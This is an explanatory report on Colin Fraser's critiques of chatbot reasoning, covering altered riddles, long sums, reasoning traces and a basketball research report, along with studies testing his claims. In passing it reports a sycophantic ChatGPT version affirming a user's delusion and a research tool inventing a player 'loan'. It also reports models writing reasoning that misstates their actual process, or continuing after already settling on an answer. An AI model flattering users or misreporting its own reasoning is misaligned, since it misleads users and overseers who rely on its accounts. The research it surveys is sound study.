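# Colin Fraser's criticism of claims about AI reasoning and AI danger

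## Who Colin Fraser is and how he explains chatbots

Colin Fraser is a data scientist in Vancouver, Canada, who writes about the errors of chatbots such as ChatGPT. On X, he posts screenshots of conversations in which a chatbot fails at something that looks easy. In longer essays on Medium, he explains why he thinks such failures happen. Chatbots run on language models, which developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and then use to generate text. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have argued about whether language models reason and how dangerous they could become. People have used Fraser's examples in both arguments.

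Fraser drew press attention in February 2024 for a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, described him as a Vancouver-based data scientist, and Gizmodo reported that he worked at Meta, the company that owns Facebook. He was still at Meta in the spring of 2025, when Ben Riley's newsletter, *Cognitive Resonance*, published a long interview with him. Meta builds its own language models, but the ones Fraser discusses in the interview come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

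His essays include "Who are we talking to when we talk to these bots?", "Hallucinations, Errors, and Dreams", "ChatGPT: Automatic expensive BS at scale" and "Generative AI is a hammer and no one knows what is and isn't a nail". The essay on hallucinations came out about a year before the interview, so around spring 2024. This report's account of the essays relies on that interview and on other writers.

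### The missing ending

Fraser's main thesis, as he put it to Ben Riley, is that generative systems do one thing in training and another in use. He starts with an older kind of program that sorts pictures by whether they contain a bird. Its developers show it many pictures whose correct labels they know, and the program adjusts until its outputs match the labels. When they then use it on new pictures, it does exactly what it did in training, which is to predict whether there is a bird.

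The training of a language model starts out the same way. The developers take a passage, cut off the end, and have the model predict what stood there. A right answer exists, namely the word that the writer of the passage wrote. But when a user types "hello" into a chatbot, the software hands the model that text as though somebody had removed the rest of it, and nobody has. "There's not a correct next token", Fraser says. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which these models handle text.)

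Training raises the probability P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) that the model assigns to wₙ, the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. In use, the model computes the same kind of probabilities, but there is no true wₙ. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

A new picture has no label either, but anyone can look at it and see whether it contains a bird. There is no similar way to check which word should follow "hello", because nothing about the word determines the answer.

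On Fraser's account, a language model fills in an ending that never existed, and it does so in the same way whether the result is true or false. A false statement that the model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, which suggests a malfunction, but Fraser thinks the model is working normally. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, held a similar view in a post that Willison (2023) quoted. He called language models "dream machines" and said that a prompt starts the dream, which people call hallucination only when it strays into falsehood. He added that the dream usually ends up somewhere useful, which Fraser does not emphasize.

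This gives reason to doubt that anyone can benchmark hallucinations, that is, measure with a standard test how often a model produces them. Ben Riley credits Fraser with this point and illustrates it with the question "what is two plus two?" A person who hears it thinks "four", but a model might well begin with "The", on its way to "The sum of two plus two is four", and there are endless other acceptable answers. One can score the bird program by counting how often its output matches the label, but to score a chatbot, someone has to judge whether a whole passage is true, however it is worded. Fraser agreed, and said one hopes that the model finds some symbolic representation of the sum and then carries out the addition. He considers whether it does so a really complicated question.

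Riley's summary, that benchmarking hallucinations is basically impossible, goes too far for questions like this one. There may be endless correct wordings, but "The sum is five" is still wrong. Test-makers rely on this when they grade only the final answer, and so does Fraser when he posts a screenshot as a mistake. The argument is stronger for open-ended output. Someone grading a chatbot's biography of a politician must first decide which statements to check and how much an omission counts, and a good score on a hundred such biographies is only a rough guide to the next.

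### Which next word?

The standard short explanation of a chatbot is that it predicts the next word, and Riley asked Fraser what text that word continues.

For a base model (Fraser says "foundation model"), which is a language model trained only to continue text, Fraser takes "the next word" to mean the next word according to everything people have put on the internet. He admits that he doesn't know exactly what that means, though he can at least imagine it meaning something. The simplest ancestor of such a model counts pairs of words. If "peanut" occurs 100 times in a collection of texts and "butter" follows it 60 times, the program gives "butter" a probability of 0.6 after "peanut". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described models of this sort in 1948. A large neural network takes the idea to an extreme. It computes the probability from the last several thousand words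 with a very complicated nonlinear function, which requires a lot of data and computing power. The output is "sort of an average" of all the text that went in.

Base models produce falsehoods, offensive passages and merely weird text, so companies train them further to shape their answers. In this stage, called post-training, companies collect examples of what they want the model to produce, often written by people, and ask users which of two responses they prefer. Training on these preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fraser describes its target as the probability that a reader will give the output a thumbs up.

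After that, it is no longer clear what "next word" refers to. The model's output balances what one would expect from human text against what the model estimates, perhaps wrongly, will please the raters. Truth affects the output only so far as the original text was true or the raters could recognise and reward it.

Fraser argues that a model can get better in one area without getting better in another. His example is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in the spring of 2025 and soon withdrew because it praised its users and agreed with nearly anything. Fraser told it that the actor Ben Affleck was sending him messages through his films. The chatbot suggested rituals to test whether this was true, and eventually assured him that he was right and had a spiritual connection with Affleck. Fraser doubts that OpenAI tried a prompt like this before the release. He guesses that the company saw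 better results on the things it was trying to improve and shipped the model.

This is one conversation with a version that OpenAI withdrew, so it doesn't show how often the model went along with such delusions. Fraser also said that he had not read OpenAI's report on what went wrong. But the episode fits his description of post-training fairly well. Raters tend to like agreement, and training a model to please them does not separately teach it to stop agreeing when a user has a delusion like the one about Ben Affleck.

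Fraser's description leaves out a kind of post-training in which developers train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes a complete attempt, the program checks it, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek relied heavily on this method for R1, its January 2025 model. Such training does supply right answers, and it avoids the difficulty with "two plus two" because every wording that arrives at four earns the same reward. It also narrows the gap between training and use, because in both the model answers a question instead of guessing at a removed ending.

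Fraser's contrast between the bird program and the language model therefore describes base models well, but is less accurate for models with a lot of this later training. He grants in the interview that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are clearly better at certain tasks, though he is puzzled by what role the written steps play. His argument still holds for answers that no program can check, such as a piece of advice or a reply to a man who thinks a film star is signalling to him. Even on mathematics, the checker is normally absent once the model is in use, so the user sees a fluent answer whether or not it is correct.

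### ChatGPT as a fictional character

According to Fraser, post-training makes the model sound like "whatever the AI company decides". If so, the company is in effect designing somebody for the user to talk to. Fraser says his most discussed essay is the one in which he calls ChatGPT a fictional character. This is presumably "Who are we talking to when we talk to these bots?" One reader of Ben Riley's interview uses that essay in a workshop meant to dispel the illusion that chatbots are intelligent conversation partners.

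Others had the same thought, including the digital historian Ben Schmidt (2023). In February of that year, his *You've never talked to a language model* argued that a language model predicts both sides of a conversation rather than taking part in it, and that the software merely prevents it from writing the human's lines. Schmidt compares it to a chess engine. Two people would be thrown if the board were turned around in the middle of their game, because each had plans, but two engines would carry on as if nothing had happened. On this view, the model is the author of a character, and believing that the character is a person makes as much sense as believing that Hamlet is one.

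Schmidt was writing about the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, code-named Sydney. Its developers had given the model a text describing how a good chatbot behaves, and the model generated a character to fit that description. Schmidt uses this to explain some of the chatbot's odd failures. It claimed to have consulted websites when it had not, because a better chatbot would have consulted them. After the character declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose, it kept returning to the subject, because a person in a story who confesses a secret love does not drop it a moment later. On this view, users should expect an erratic fictional character rather than a search engine. Schmidt recommended this view to protect people who talk to chatbots, and did not think it made chatbots harmless.

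Fintan Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) develops a similar idea into a philosophical theory and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. Mallory, a philosopher then at the University of Oslo, begins with a puzzle. Most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is meaningless, partly because the program has no intention to communicate and follows no convention that it could have chosen to break. Yet someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory explains this as make-believe. When an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience can imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text is a prop that has no literal meaning but has a meaning within the game the user plays with it. People also use such games to learn about the real world, as when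 someone explains where Crotone is by pointing to the arch of the Italian boot.

So a fictional speaker can still be a source of knowledge, and the user need not be deluded. Mallory discusses the best-known case of supposed delusion, which involves the secretary of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. She had watched him build ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory thinks that she was imagining, and that it is quite rational to imagine that a machine is an intelligent agent while believing that it isn't. He denies only that delusion is the normal case, not that it occurs.

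Mallory calls chatbots fictional speakers, but he also likens them to scientific instruments and models, which give people knowledge too. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that if scientific theories and models are all fictions in the same sense, calling a chatbot a merely fictional speaker hardly distinguishes it from a literal one. A study of chatbots as narrative characters, *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), raises a different difficulty. It discusses the transcript of Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing and notes that readers of novels remain aware of the fiction and do not generally take the characters for sentient beings. A chatbot user has no title page to remind him that he is reading fiction, so the claim that ChatGPT is a fictional character works better as a warning than as a description of how people already treat it.

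The most direct challenge to the comparison with Hamlet is *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), by the London philosophers Keeling and Street. They argue that the characters in chatbot conversations plausibly have minds, with beliefs and intentions. They are arguing against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, not Fraser. Birch holds that the persistent companion is an illusion, since ten exchanges in one conversation may run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation rather than in any one copy of the model, and that what it picked up earlier can shape what it does later, whichever copy is running.

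Keeling and Street argue that the character has a mind using a test from Daniel Dennett, under which something has mental states if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour accurately and reliably. Invented characters can come close to passing. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, a player named Callum can predict what the Ruthless Queen will do from her desire for order at court. But he can predict it just as well from the psychology of Roberta, who plays her, and thinking about Roberta also works when she steps out of her role, so he doesn't need to attribute a mind to the Queen. Keeling and Street say a chatbot's character has no such player behind it. They cite research from the AI company Anthropic which found that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, post-trained models behave much like base models and show no unified psychology. They also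 argue that the character isn't only in the user's head, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who separately guess whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check their guesses against its reply, but they would have no way to check guesses about Wilson's opinions.

This addresses the weak point of Schmidt's analogy, which is that Hamlet's author had a mind and the language model, by Schmidt's own account, does not. But the argument depends on Dennett's view of what a mind is, which Keeling and Street do not try to establish. They take no position on whether chatbot characters are conscious. They also treat these characters as a separate class from the characters of novels, so someone could accept their conclusion and still agree with Fraser that a company made the character up.

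They also concede that in some conversations, a plain description of what the model does will predict its replies as well as any talk of beliefs. A chatbot told to be a pirate will produce the usual pirate phrases, which can be predicted without a theory of the pirate's mind. Fraser uses his tests to look for more cases like this. He expected early models to recommend switching doors in a well-known game-show puzzle even after he made the doors transparent, because nearly everything written about the puzzle recommends switching. The model he tried almost always did recommend it.

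## Riddles changed so that the familiar answer is wrong

### The transparent doors

The game-show puzzle is the Monty Hall problem, named after the longtime host of *Let's Make a Deal*. In the version that opens Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks a door. The host then opens one of the others to reveal a goat and asks whether she wants to switch to the last door.

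The contestant should switch, provided that the host knows where the car is and always shows a goat. Her first pick is right one time in three, and in those games switching loses. In the rest, the car is behind one of the two doors she did not pick. The host has to open the other one, so the door he leaves shut has the car behind it. Switching therefore wins with probability 2/3. Many people expect switching to make no difference, which is why so much has been written to explain that it does.

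Fraser made the doors in the Monty Hall problem transparent, so the player can see that the car is behind the door she picked. The usual 2/3 chance of winning by switching depends on her not knowing where the car is. Since she can see it, she is certain to win by keeping her door.

As Fraser had predicted, the model he tried, which he remembers as GPT-3, still told him to switch. He told Ben Riley that when he objected that the doors were transparent, the model called this a common misconception.

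The model's reply to Fraser's objection is more revealing than its first mistake. A model might miss one word in a long question, but the objection repeated the word and based an argument on it. In articles about Monty Hall, a person who objects to switching is nearly always wrong and an explanation of the mistake follows, and the model continued the conversation in the same way.

In *Misguided Attention* (2024), the GitHub user cpldcpu collects similar puzzles, including several versions of Monty Hall. In one, two doors hide luxury cars and the third hides a donkey, and the host reveals a car. The player's first pick is a car two times in three, and in those games the last door hides the donkey, so she should stay. According to cpldcpu, most models gave a strategy for winning the donkey instead of a car. This version is a harder test than Fraser's because it still requires working out the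 probabilities. Other prompts in the collection need hardly any thought, such as one that asks whether to divert a trolley from five dead people towards a living one.

cpldcpu compares the failure to the Einstellung effect, the tendency of people to apply a routine they have learned to a problem that it doesn't fit. So the mistake is not peculiar to machines, and a fair test has to give the same altered puzzles to people.

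### The surgeon

Fraser's other well-known example is based on a riddle in which a car crash kills a man and injures his son. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they picture a surgeon as a man. The altered versions change the story so that this answer is wrong. Fraser said in 2025 that the companies had not managed to "iron that one out", although he did not give Riley his exact wording of the riddle.

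The prompt engineer Riley Goodside wrote the bluntest version. In his riddle, an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he can't operate because the boy is his son. The riddle asks how this is possible, even though its wording already gives the answer. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had just released. Claude answered that the boy must have two fathers.

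That differs slightly from the familiar answer. The model didn't call the surgeon the mother, so it did register that he was male. But the transcript that Willison posted under his GitHub name, simonw (2025), begins with an explanation that the riddle plays on assumptions about gender roles, which is true of the original. The model kept the original's moral and looked for a surprising family to fit it, so "recall" here has to cover more than repeating a stored answer.

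OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, also failed a version of this riddle. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter *One Useful Thing*, changed the surgeon's line to say that he *can* operate, and o3 replied that it really was that simple and that the surgeon was the boy's mother. One of Mollick's readers admitted to first taking "can" for a typo, and pointed out that o3 corrected itself on a second try. The reader's mistake suggests a defence of the models. People often mistype, and someone who mistypes a famous riddle probably wants the famous answer. But this defence only covers changes small enough to be slips, and nobody writes "emphatically male" or "transparent" by accident.

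### Testing the explanation on models and people

If Fraser is right that models recall the answer that usually goes with the wording, a model should do worse on an altered riddle the better it knows the original. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues tested this at Princeton in June 2026 in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is possible without any trick.

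They gave each of the 60 items to each of nine models ten times, always in a new conversation, for a total of 5,400 responses. Another model graded the answers and recorded whether each came from taking the question literally or from looking for a trick. A person graded 240 of the answers and mostly agreed with that model. They also gave the riddles to 100 people, who each answered six on paper.

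The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

Fascendini and colleagues measured recall by giving each model the first 40% of the words of each real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. All nine models could finish the riddle about the echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the real riddle were multiplied by 1.43, and its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. If a model had a 50% chance of solving the altered riddle, that chance would fall to about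 43%.

This is what we would expect if Fraser's explanation is right, and it is better evidence than screenshots, but the effect is modest and the models differ widely. By the study's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 got 30.1% of the altered riddles right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1%, although both had memorised the same number of the originals. Gemini looked for a trick in only 3.4% of the altered riddles, while people did so in 11.6%. It also did better than people on both kinds of riddle. Memorising the familiar answer makes the mistake more likely, but a model that has memorised it can still get the altered riddle right. Fascendini and colleagues do not explain what makes Gemini different.

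The comparison with people has some problems. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle but couldn't do the same for the models, so on the real riddles they were partly comparing people who had to solve them with models that had memorized them. Each person also got three real and three altered riddles in one sitting and had a chance to notice that some had no trick, while the models got one riddle at a time.

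The questions may also mislead. If there are six eggs in a basket, five people take one each, and someone asks how it is possible that one egg is left, a listener may reasonably suspect a trick. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier comparison, arguing that questions which invite a reasonable inference mislead both people and weaker models, and that the comparison overrated the people and underrated the models. In the Princeton study, though, people read the same "How is this possible?" and seldom looked for a trick, while the models looked for one in about half of the altered riddles. The wording can explain some of the models' mistakes but not the difference between them and people.

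A more serious limit is that Fascendini and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for every model. They also asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which leaves little room to work anything out. Their results describe how models respond when they answer immediately, as a person does who gives the familiar answer before hearing the whole riddle.

### Giving the model time to reason

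A Google DeepMind study, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), did include reasoning models. The researchers made 97 well-known logic puzzles trivial, changing each as little as possible, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers, and each person toggles every locker whose number is a multiple of their place in line. Ten lockers end up open, which takes some number theory to see. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past. The first opens every locker and the second closes every other one, so 50 stay open. A Gemini model still answered 10.

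Every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The reasoning models did better on the trivial versions, with o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both scoring 59.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 62.9%. The best was o3, which scored 87.6% on the originals and 74.2% on the trivial versions.

Malek and colleagues also checked whether the models just couldn't do the easy problems. They took 64 of the unpuzzles with short answers and had models retell them in a new setting with the same logic. One of these unpuzzles is based on a puzzle about purple, yellow and maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. The familiar puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and the answer is no. The unpuzzle has 15 purple ones instead, so the purple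 and yellow chameleons can pair off until only maroon ones are left. The retold version has equal numbers of Spurs and Arsenal supporters, who become Chelsea supporters when they pair off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these 64 problems.

| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
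| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All the models improved when the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle, which supports Fraser because the logic had not changed. But here o3 did slightly better on the trivial versions than on the originals, as one would expect from a person.

The written solutions show that o1 relied on recall even for some correct answers. It correctly answered "yes" for the 15 purple chameleons, but it reused the argument that proves the original puzzle impossible. In the changed puzzle, that argument rules out every colour except maroon, and o1 took this as proof that the chameleons could all turn maroon. It never gave the simple reason, which is that the purple and yellow ones can pair off. Malek and colleagues found leftovers like this from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions.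 In 22 of them, o1 gave a wrong answer with a near copy of the original solution.

None of these percentages measures how often models fail on altered puzzles in general, because the people who wrote the unpuzzles had instructions to keep only changes that still fooled large models. A retold version was kept only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, which makes the retold versions look easier. That selection can't fully explain the improvement, since R1 and Claude 3.7 wrote none of the retold versions and still did better on them.

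Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues at Arizona State University credit Fraser as the inspiration for the 149 variants of 25 familiar puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025). GPT-4o solved 29.5% of the variants and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.4%. The best results were 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59.7% for o3. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o didn't, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 didn't.

Some of the mistakes are as obvious as those in Fraser's examples. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose the safest of three rooms, one of which holds lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the usual version, the lions have gone years without food and are dead. A model chose the lions' room and said that after three days they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone.

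Other variants are poor tests. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. A model that answered that the river was frozen would have been marked wrong. The heat perhaps makes the bald dog the better guess, but the answer isn't obvious, so a model could miss it for reasons other than habit. In another, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the model has to give the chance of a collision. The expected answer is zero. One model wrote that it took this to mean that each ant picks a direction at random, and then solved the usual puzzle correctly. Many people would read the garbled sentence the same way. The 59.7% for o3 is therefore probably too low as a measure of its reasoning, although it is hard to say by how much.

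So extended reasoning helps a good deal, but it had not removed the problem by 2025. cpldcpu reported that results on *Misguided Attention* kept improving, especially with OpenAI's o1, which could correct early mistakes before answering. The Princeton study tested newer models but did not let them reason first. None of these studies shows how the leading models of late 2026 do on altered riddles when they can reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1% without reasoning first, which suggests that the best of them may now make few such mistakes.

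### Do companies train on Fraser's examples?

Fraser attributes newer models' success with the transparent doors to training on the puzzle. He told Riley he was "quite sure" that OpenAI was training on his specific examples, and he suspected that companies were fixing the obvious cases one by one. If he is right, a model's correct answer to his puzzle is not evidence that it can solve other altered puzzles.

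The clearest sign that a company paid attention to such puzzles is a line in Anthropic's February 2025 system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the text that the software puts in front of every conversation. When given a classic puzzle, Claude was to quote every premise word for word before answering, "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant". Willison took this as a workaround for the ease with which altered riddles fooled models. The line shows that somebody at Anthropic knew about this type of failure and wanted to reduce it. But it isn't training, since a system prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. It also mentions no particular riddle, and Fraser accused a different company.

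Such an instruction can help a little. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five smaller models to read each puzzle twice and not to use memorised solutions, accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points.

Fraser's examples could also have entered the training data without anyone at OpenAI deliberately adding them. Companies collect text from the internet, and by 2025 that text included his posts and other people's discussions of them. By Fraser's own account of how models work, a model trained on that text should become more likely to answer that one should keep the transparent door, but the answer would still come from recall.

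Patching one example at a time would not explain the wider improvement. Malek and colleagues wrote their trivial puzzles for their own study, so OpenAI had probably not trained on many of them, yet o3 solved 74.2% of them and GPT-4o only 19.6%. Part of the gap may exist because the writers kept puzzles that had fooled older models. The surgeon riddle also counts against Fraser's theory. It was at least as famous as the transparent doors puzzle, and a company fixing embarrassing examples one by one would surely have started with it.

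Anthropic dropped the line about puzzles from the system prompt for Claude 4 in May 2025. Willison wondered whether the new models could do without it, and put it back to see whether it would help Claude Sonnet 4 with Goodside's surgeon riddle. In the transcript he posted as simonw (2025), the model quoted the riddle and wrote that it contained "an important modification", but did not identify the surgeon as the boy's father until Willison had prompted it several times.

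## What a wrong sum or a faulty report shows

Fraser told Ben Riley that by the spring of 2025 he was running out of riddles. Some of his other tests don't use a famous text that the model could recall. The simplest is a long sum. Chatbots rarely fail at two plus two and can handle quite large numbers, but Fraser found that even the best began to fail at around 40 digits. He concluded that if a model gets a 40-digit sum wrong, "that means it wasn't adding".

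### Forty-digit sums

Fraser uses "adding" to mean a procedure in which you line the numbers up, add each column from the right and carry the one. It works at any length, so a child who knows it can add 40-digit numbers, though slowly, but she may still get them wrong. If she makes a mistake in one column out of a hundred, her chance of getting through 40 columns without a mistake is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About a third of her answers are then wrong, even though she was adding the whole time. We can't distinguish her from someone who is guessing by looking at one wrong answer, but we might by looking at many, because the two make different mistakes.

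Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) made such a collection for *AI-rithmetic*. They gave each of several models 100 sums at every length from one digit to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. All the models that worked without running code got much worse as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one kind, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways, so the columns don't line up. In the other, it gets a carry wrong in a borderline case, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10.

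A program that writes a sum from left to right has trouble when one carry depends on another. The first digit of 145 + 158 = 303 depends on whether the tens column carries, and because the tens digits add up to 9, that column carries only if the units column does. A person working from the right has already added the units, but the model has to write the first digit before the others. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models use a shortcut that looks only one digit ahead. It works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more, because the carries get more complicated.

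About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 40-digit sum has about eight. Bie and colleagues found that several models behaved much as if they tossed a biased coin at each one. If a model has probability p of making a mistake at each of n borderline columns, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 8, that is 66%, almost the same as the child's result.

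Other patterns are unlike a child's. GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, whereas a person using the school method would not find 42 digits easier than 40. This is probably because GPT-5's software splits long numbers into three-digit tokens and puts any leftover digits in a shorter token.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path inside the model estimates the answer, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it did this, Claude describes carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers think it learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them.

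Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They concluded that it generally gets the column totals right but makes mistakes on the carry, which it seems to represent as a continuous estimate instead of a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Their contribution to the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which is rounded down to give a carry of 1. A slightly inaccurate estimate would still give 1. If the true value were 0.99, the same inaccuracy could change the carry from 0 to 1, and the model's mistakes did cluster near such thresholds. Wen and colleagues could also read the correct digit from the model's internal activity in cases where it wrote a wrong one.

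Fraser's inference fails because a model can get a long sum wrong while doing most of what addition requires. He is right that such a model isn't following a procedure that works at any length. The type of network is not the cause, since *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes tiny networks, trained only on sums and subtractions, many of which learned an exact method and got more than 99.999% of their answers right. General-purpose models have learned something rougher, and Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Modular Arithmetic* that there was still no unified account of it.

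The point at which models fail also changes. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that OpenAI's o1 struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four. A model that can run code hardly needs to do the arithmetic itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on Google's sums when it could run code, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

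### 5.9 and 5.11

Fraser also gave models short, simple problems in which one number ended in .9 and another in .11, and said that they got them wrong about half the time. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's user forum, people discuss the same failure with 5.9 − 5.11, which is 0.79. One of them found that the model got it right if the first number was written as 5.90. The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar test with 10.9 = x + 10.11. GPT-5 gave −0.21 in one mode of Microsoft's office software and a different answer in another.

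The confusion may come from version numbers, which are common on the internet and in which 5.11 comes after 5.9, though none of these tests shows that. But the extra zero makes no difference to anyone who understands decimals, and a model whose answer depends on it has at best a patchy grasp of them. This counts against the models more than the 40-digit sum does, because a small error rate over many steps can't explain it.

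Fraser saw DeepSeek's reasoning model repeatedly get a problem of this kind wrong. It eventually argued that its wrong answer was right after all, and the argument seemed to rely on rules of mathematics that don't exist.

### Do the written steps do any work?

DeepSeek's model shows its reasoning in full, and Fraser noticed that it would find the right answer quickly, write "But wait", try a wrong answer and start again. This reminded him of his own thinking, but he didn't take the resemblance as a good sign. His inner monologue may be the product of some process that doesn't happen in language, just as he can catch a ball without telling himself where to run. He suspected "a bit of cargo cult stuff", meaning that the model produces text that looks like the monologue without having the process behind it. He was persuaded by the fact that reasoning models treat an easy problem the same way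 as a hard one.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on a later version of the same DeepSeek model and on an OpenAI model. They stopped at many points in the written reasoning and tried to predict which of four multiple-choice answers the model would end up giving. They did this in three ways:

- A small program, called a probe, read the answer from the model's internal activity.
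- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- A second model read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On questions that mostly require recalling facts, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the start, well before the second model could find it in the text. DeepSeek's model had in effect settled on an answer and kept writing as though it hadn't, which is close to what Fraser suspected. But on graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the model was working towards its answer as it wrote. The "But wait" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed a lot, although not always at the same step, so they weren't just for show. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on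 the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Fraser had been trying easy problems, where much of the circling was unnecessary.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) took three versions of a small open model, Olmo 3, from successive stages of post-training and had each finish sums from steps that another had written. All three did best with steps from the last version, which had trained on tasks with checkable answers. This suggests that the content of the steps affects the answer. The benefit was modest, however, as the last version scored 6.2 percentage points higher with written steps than without, and the other two did not improve significantly.

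The steps a model writes out are sometimes false. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found the intermediate step it wrote, the square root of 64, inside the model too. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

The newest models may need fewer steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, Astra can solve problems with less written reasoning than its predecessor. But it still seemed to have trouble hiding its reasoning on complex tasks when testers asked it to, which suggests that it needs the steps there. Needing the steps doesn't make them a record of human-like thought. Fraser's cargo-cult comparison doesn't separate whether the steps resemble what happens in a person from whether they help to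 produce the answer, and there is much better evidence that they help.

### Thirty basketball teams

Fraser also looked for tasks where a model has to be right about many things at once. He asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report, about the latest game of each of the 30 teams in the NBA, the North American basketball league. He wanted the starting line-ups and a few other details, such as who had the most rebounds. The report was right for about nine teams. It listed RJ Barrett as a starter for both the Toronto Raptors and the New York Knicks, and explained that he was "on loan". NBA teams don't lend each other players, and the Knicks had traded Barrett to the Raptors for OG Anunoby.

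Fraser called the report useless. Even a much better tool could easily make a mistake somewhere in a report like this. If each of 30 entries is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole report is right with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 0.9 per entry, the probability falls to about 4%.

By the same arithmetic, getting nine of 30 line-ups right is less bad than it looks. Each line-up has five names, so a tool that got each name right 79% of the time would get all five right 31% of the time, or in about nine of the 30 line-ups. To get all 150 names right in nine reports out of ten, it could make no more than about one mistake per 1,400 names.

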